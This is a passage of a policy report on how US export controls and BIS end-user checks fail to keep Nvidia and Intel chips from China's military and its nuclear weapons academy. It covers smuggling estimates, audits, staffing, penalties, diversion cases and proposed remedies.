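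John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study, replies that the records show "directly and irrefutably" that US technology equips the Chinese military. That claim is too strong, because the records don't document deliveries. Still, it would be surprising if none of the suppliers had delivered, and "a few dozen" looks too low because the military named specific accelerators in more than 540 records.

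Nvidia is largely right about scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 56 chips that C4ADS counted are less than one ten-thousandth of the central estimate and too few to train a leading language model.

But the military does not have to train its own model. The Emerging Technology Observatory finds that China's commercial laboratories develop the country's most capable models and the military puts them to use. Adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one server with eight H200s would be enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons development. Password cracking can also be done on a small machine, because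 each guess is independent of the others and the chips barely need to communicate. In January 2024 a military cyber unit in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

Simulation is the use most relevant to the academy, and a few chips can be useful for that too. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics calculations, for 375,000 yuan. An A100 performs about 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so 24 perform about 233 trillion. That is roughly eight times the capacity of the four V100s in the academy's 2020 tender, and enough for a research group to develop codes and run moderate-sized problems. It is also less than a quarter of 1 percent of the 100-petaflop threshold in the US supercomputer rule, so Nvidia's point about numbers also applies to the largest weapons simulations.

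Its claim about domestic chips is harder to assess. Chinese military units request Huawei's AI chips and have awarded contracts to companies that use them. But they also kept requesting Nvidia's chips through 2025, when domestic chips were available and American ones had become harder to buy. Deng expects adapting a model to be significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. The academy's 2024 call for research on domestic supercomputers suggests that software matters too.

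Costello told The New York Times that the controls slowed the military down and forced it to compromise, in some cases by accepting lower technical requirements. He estimated that it took about a year to find new suppliers and other ways around the rules.

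## What enforcement records show about end-user checks and BIS capacity

The firms that sold US chips to the academy and to listed universities were in China, where US officials have few powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore depends heavily on sellers to find out who their customers are. It also sends officers to visit a small number of buyers after delivery.

### How a seller checks a buyer

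BIS describes the seller's end-user check in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A seller first works out whether the product is subject to the EAR and whether exporting it to China requires a licence. The seller then compares the names and addresses of everyone in the deal with the Entity List and other US lists. It asks who will use the product and for what, and often gets the answer in a signed statement. Throughout, it looks for "red flags", such as a customer who won't discuss the end use or a product that does not suit the customer's business. If it finds one, it has to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or drop the sale.

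The guidance generally allows a seller to accept what the customer tells it unless there is a red flag, so the check weakens with each resale. A chipmaker can examine a distributor that has offices, accounts and a trading history. But the distributor orders stock before it has buyers, so it doesn't yet know who will use the chips. The reseller that buys from the distributor may be stocking up too. By the time the academy issues a tender, the earlier sellers may all have completed their checks properly.

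The last seller knows the most about the end user but has the least reason to act on that knowledge, because applying for a licence to supply the academy would almost certainly lose it the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List between April and December 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, and only for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

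### Official visits

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026), which mainly concerns Russia, explains how the government's own end-use checks work. BIS specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, arranges a visit. The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence.

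BIS then gives the check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company could not be found at its address. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on an internal watch list.

The auditors found the choice of sites haphazard. Most of the specialists they interviewed did not know about or use the main targeting guidelines. One specialist searched the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets.

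Better software would not have led BIS to the academy. US shipping records cover goods that leave the United States, so they would not include an Nvidia card shipped directly from Taiwan to a Chinese distributor. They would include an Intel processor exported from the United States, but list the distributor as the buyer. The later resale to the academy creates no US record.

In China, US officers also need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, they request visits through the ministry, whose officials accompany them. They can't arrive unannounced, and the ministry seems very unlikely to take them into a nuclear weapons laboratory. Since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its public Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List.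 The academy is already on the Entity List, so this policy doesn't threaten it. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing in 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for extended periods, Lokmat Times reported.

The best figures for China come from a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). They combine mainland China with Hong Kong and count the post-shipment checks BIS approved, including some that never took place.

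| Fiscal year (from October) | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks approved | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The jump in 2023 followed the new policy on delays, though China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter. The academy's November 2020 tender fell in fiscal year 2021, when BIS approved one check for every 24,600 exports. BIS targets risky shipments, so a suspicious one is more likely than average to be checked. But a shipment of ordinary server processors to an established distributor would not have looked suspicious.

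Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 stayed open in the BIS case system for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99, which covered $1.75 million in goods. In 13 other cases the result was unsatisfactory, but BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations but disputed its conclusion that enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. That is true, but the checks are also its main way of confirming where exported goods have gone.

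BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. It handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for every check made before shipment.

Counts of the officers who make these visits vary. According to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler (2026)). BIS may have hired more people in between, or the larger figure may include other staff. Neither count shows how many work in mainland China.

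### Staff and budget

The bureau's work has grown faster than the staff who do it. *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the congressional audit agency GAO, found that BIS went from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects US communications networks and has little to do with export controls. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Licensing gained one position, from 217 to 218, although it processed 53 percent more applications in 2023 than in 2013. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

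Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million of that money, and Kessler described its officials as "overburdened". For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions across BIS, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Enforcement would grow to 669 positions, with 65 officials overseas.

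The 2026 proposals would therefore greatly increase BIS's budget. The House spending bill provides the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. But BIS may receive less. The administration requested $303 million for 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and the bureau received $68 million less. The dispute over cuts to BIS dates from spring 2025, when the White House withheld $20 million of emergency funds, about a tenth of the bureau's budget (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*).

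Even if BIS gets all 65 overseas officials and they make visits at the present rate, they would make fewer than 5,000 a year worldwide. More officials would help with licensed exports, where BIS knows what went where, but would do little about chips that reach China without a licence and are resold there.

### Penalties and outreach

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent figures support him. Peters testified that the enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in $192 million in civil and criminal penalties (Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*). Penalties reached about $324 million in calendar year 2025, up from $16 million the year before.

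Much of the rise came from Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips. It accounted for $95 million of the roughly $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in fiscal year 2025, and the other 52 cases brought in about $13 million. BIS describes Cadence's listed customers as critical to China's nuclear weapons modernisation, but the main one was the National University of Defense Technology, not the academy.

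Cadence also appears in the academy's records. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023) reported that in September 2022 the academy sought bidders to service circuit boards Cadence had designed. Cadence told Lin and Strumpf that it followed all the rules on listed entities. Its settlement two and a half years later is a reason to give little weight to companies' general assurances of compliance, including Intel's.

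Large fines work on companies such as Cadence because these companies have money and business in the United States. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A $374,000 fine would far exceed a small dealer's profit on four V100s, although Peters calls the financial penalties too low. But it would be difficult to collect from a firm in Sichuan. BIS can put such a firm on the Entity List, but its owner can register another, and some of the military's suppliers had only one employee.

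Meanwhile, BIS has been doing less to explain the rules. CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. In November, Powers (2026) also wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was engaging less with industry. BIS did answer 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than in the previous year, but a distributor that has never heard of the academy's trading companies would not think to ask about them.

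### Two cases where checks failed

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to illegally send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The servers were made by Super Micro, an American company whose servers often contain Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, they went through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, which stood between the manufacturer and the real buyers. If a cut-out is not on the Entity List, checking its name against the list will not flag the sale.

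One of the accused co-founded Super Micro and was an executive and board member there. If the allegations are true, someone near the top of the company was helping to get around its own checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security co-led the investigation, but its annual report does not explain what first led investigators to the scheme. The report records an indictment and no convictions. If convicted, the defendants face up to 20 years in prison.

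The government's checks can also fail. In November 2026 The New York Times investigated Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had approved to buy Nvidia's H200. The addresses of two were empty offices, and receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Their executives had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying China's military. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either the department or Nvidia was doing the necessary checks.

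One visit would have revealed that the office was empty, though an empty office does not prove that anyone diverted chips. These were licensed sales of a country-controlled chip, and such sales should get the closest scrutiny. A general-market chip gets no official review before it goes to an ordinary buyer in China.

### The dispute over who should check

When Lin and Strumpf asked BIS about the academy's purchases, the agency replied that American and foreign companies were responsible for keeping goods from listed entities. It added that for mass-market products "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking". Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former senior Commerce official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult" to enforce overseas.

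Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the government "doesn't have time to complain that these problems are tough" and promised a thorough review of BIS (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul on Reports China’s Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*). The committee published a critical report on the bureau that December. Congress has since required BIS to report to it every year on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed entities (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025). In June 2026 two senators proposed more money and new technical advisory committees for BIS (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026). Neither the reporting requirement nor the Senate bill changes what a distributor in China must find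 out before it sells a processor.

Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who reviewed the academy's papers for the Journal, proposed stopping distributors from selling the technology "when the end user is unknown". In the academy's case, this would apply to the distributor's sale to the reseller, one step before the final sale. A reseller that wanted 60 processors would have to name its customer. The distributor would have to refuse if the reseller named the academy, and a false answer would be evidence of a deliberate breach.

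The paperwork might cost less than expected. If each check took 15 minutes, a million sales would need 250,000 hours of work, or about 140 full-time staff. The industry could afford that, since China bought more than a third of the $556 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2021. Verifying the answers to each check would take far longer than 15 minutes, however. The bigger problem for distributors would be that they could no longer sell to dealers who buy for stock. Customers would wait longer, and some would turn to Chinese chips.

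Stewart's rule seems practical for data-centre cards such as the V100, which have relatively few buyers. It is much less practical for gaming cards and desktop processors, because shops sell them to the public, often inside finished computers, and the academy could send someone to buy one. The rule would also not cover general-market cards made in Asia that are not subject to the EAR.

### Would the newer remedies reach the academy?

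Four other remedies were in place or under discussion in late 2026. Most of them concern country-controlled chips.

BIS's interim final rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of processing power, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s at 4,992 units each. The server with eight H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented in 2026 reaches about 1 percent of that threshold.

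The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. This could make it harder to send servers through Southeast Asia, as prosecutors allege was done with Super Micro servers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security did not extend the rule to ordinary processors or older cards such as the V100, so it would not have affected any chip publicly identified in the academy's purchases.

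Nvidia announced expanded export control and national security programmes on 30 November, as its newly reinstated chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to testify before Congress (Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia could go further than the law requires by making its distributors identify the final customer for every data-centre card, including general-market ones, and by no longer supplying those that refused. These requirements would not bind unauthorised dealers or cover Intel's processors.

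Chip tracking would show roughly where a chip is. One method measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and servers at known locations. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips that need an export licence. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in China. It would be of little use for a chip that may lawfully be in China, because the question then is who owns it. A one-millisecond network delay adds about 100 kilometres to the estimated distance, nearly the distance from Chengdu to Mianyang. A weapons laboratory would probably also keep its computers off the internet.

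The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027, is the only one of the four that would legally restrict the resale of a general-market chip inside China. If the academy bought processors through an unlisted subsidiary, the rule would require a licence for that sale. But the academy made its known purchases in its own name, so the existing listing already applied. The rule would matter more if the academy returned to using trading companies like the ones BIS listed in 2020.
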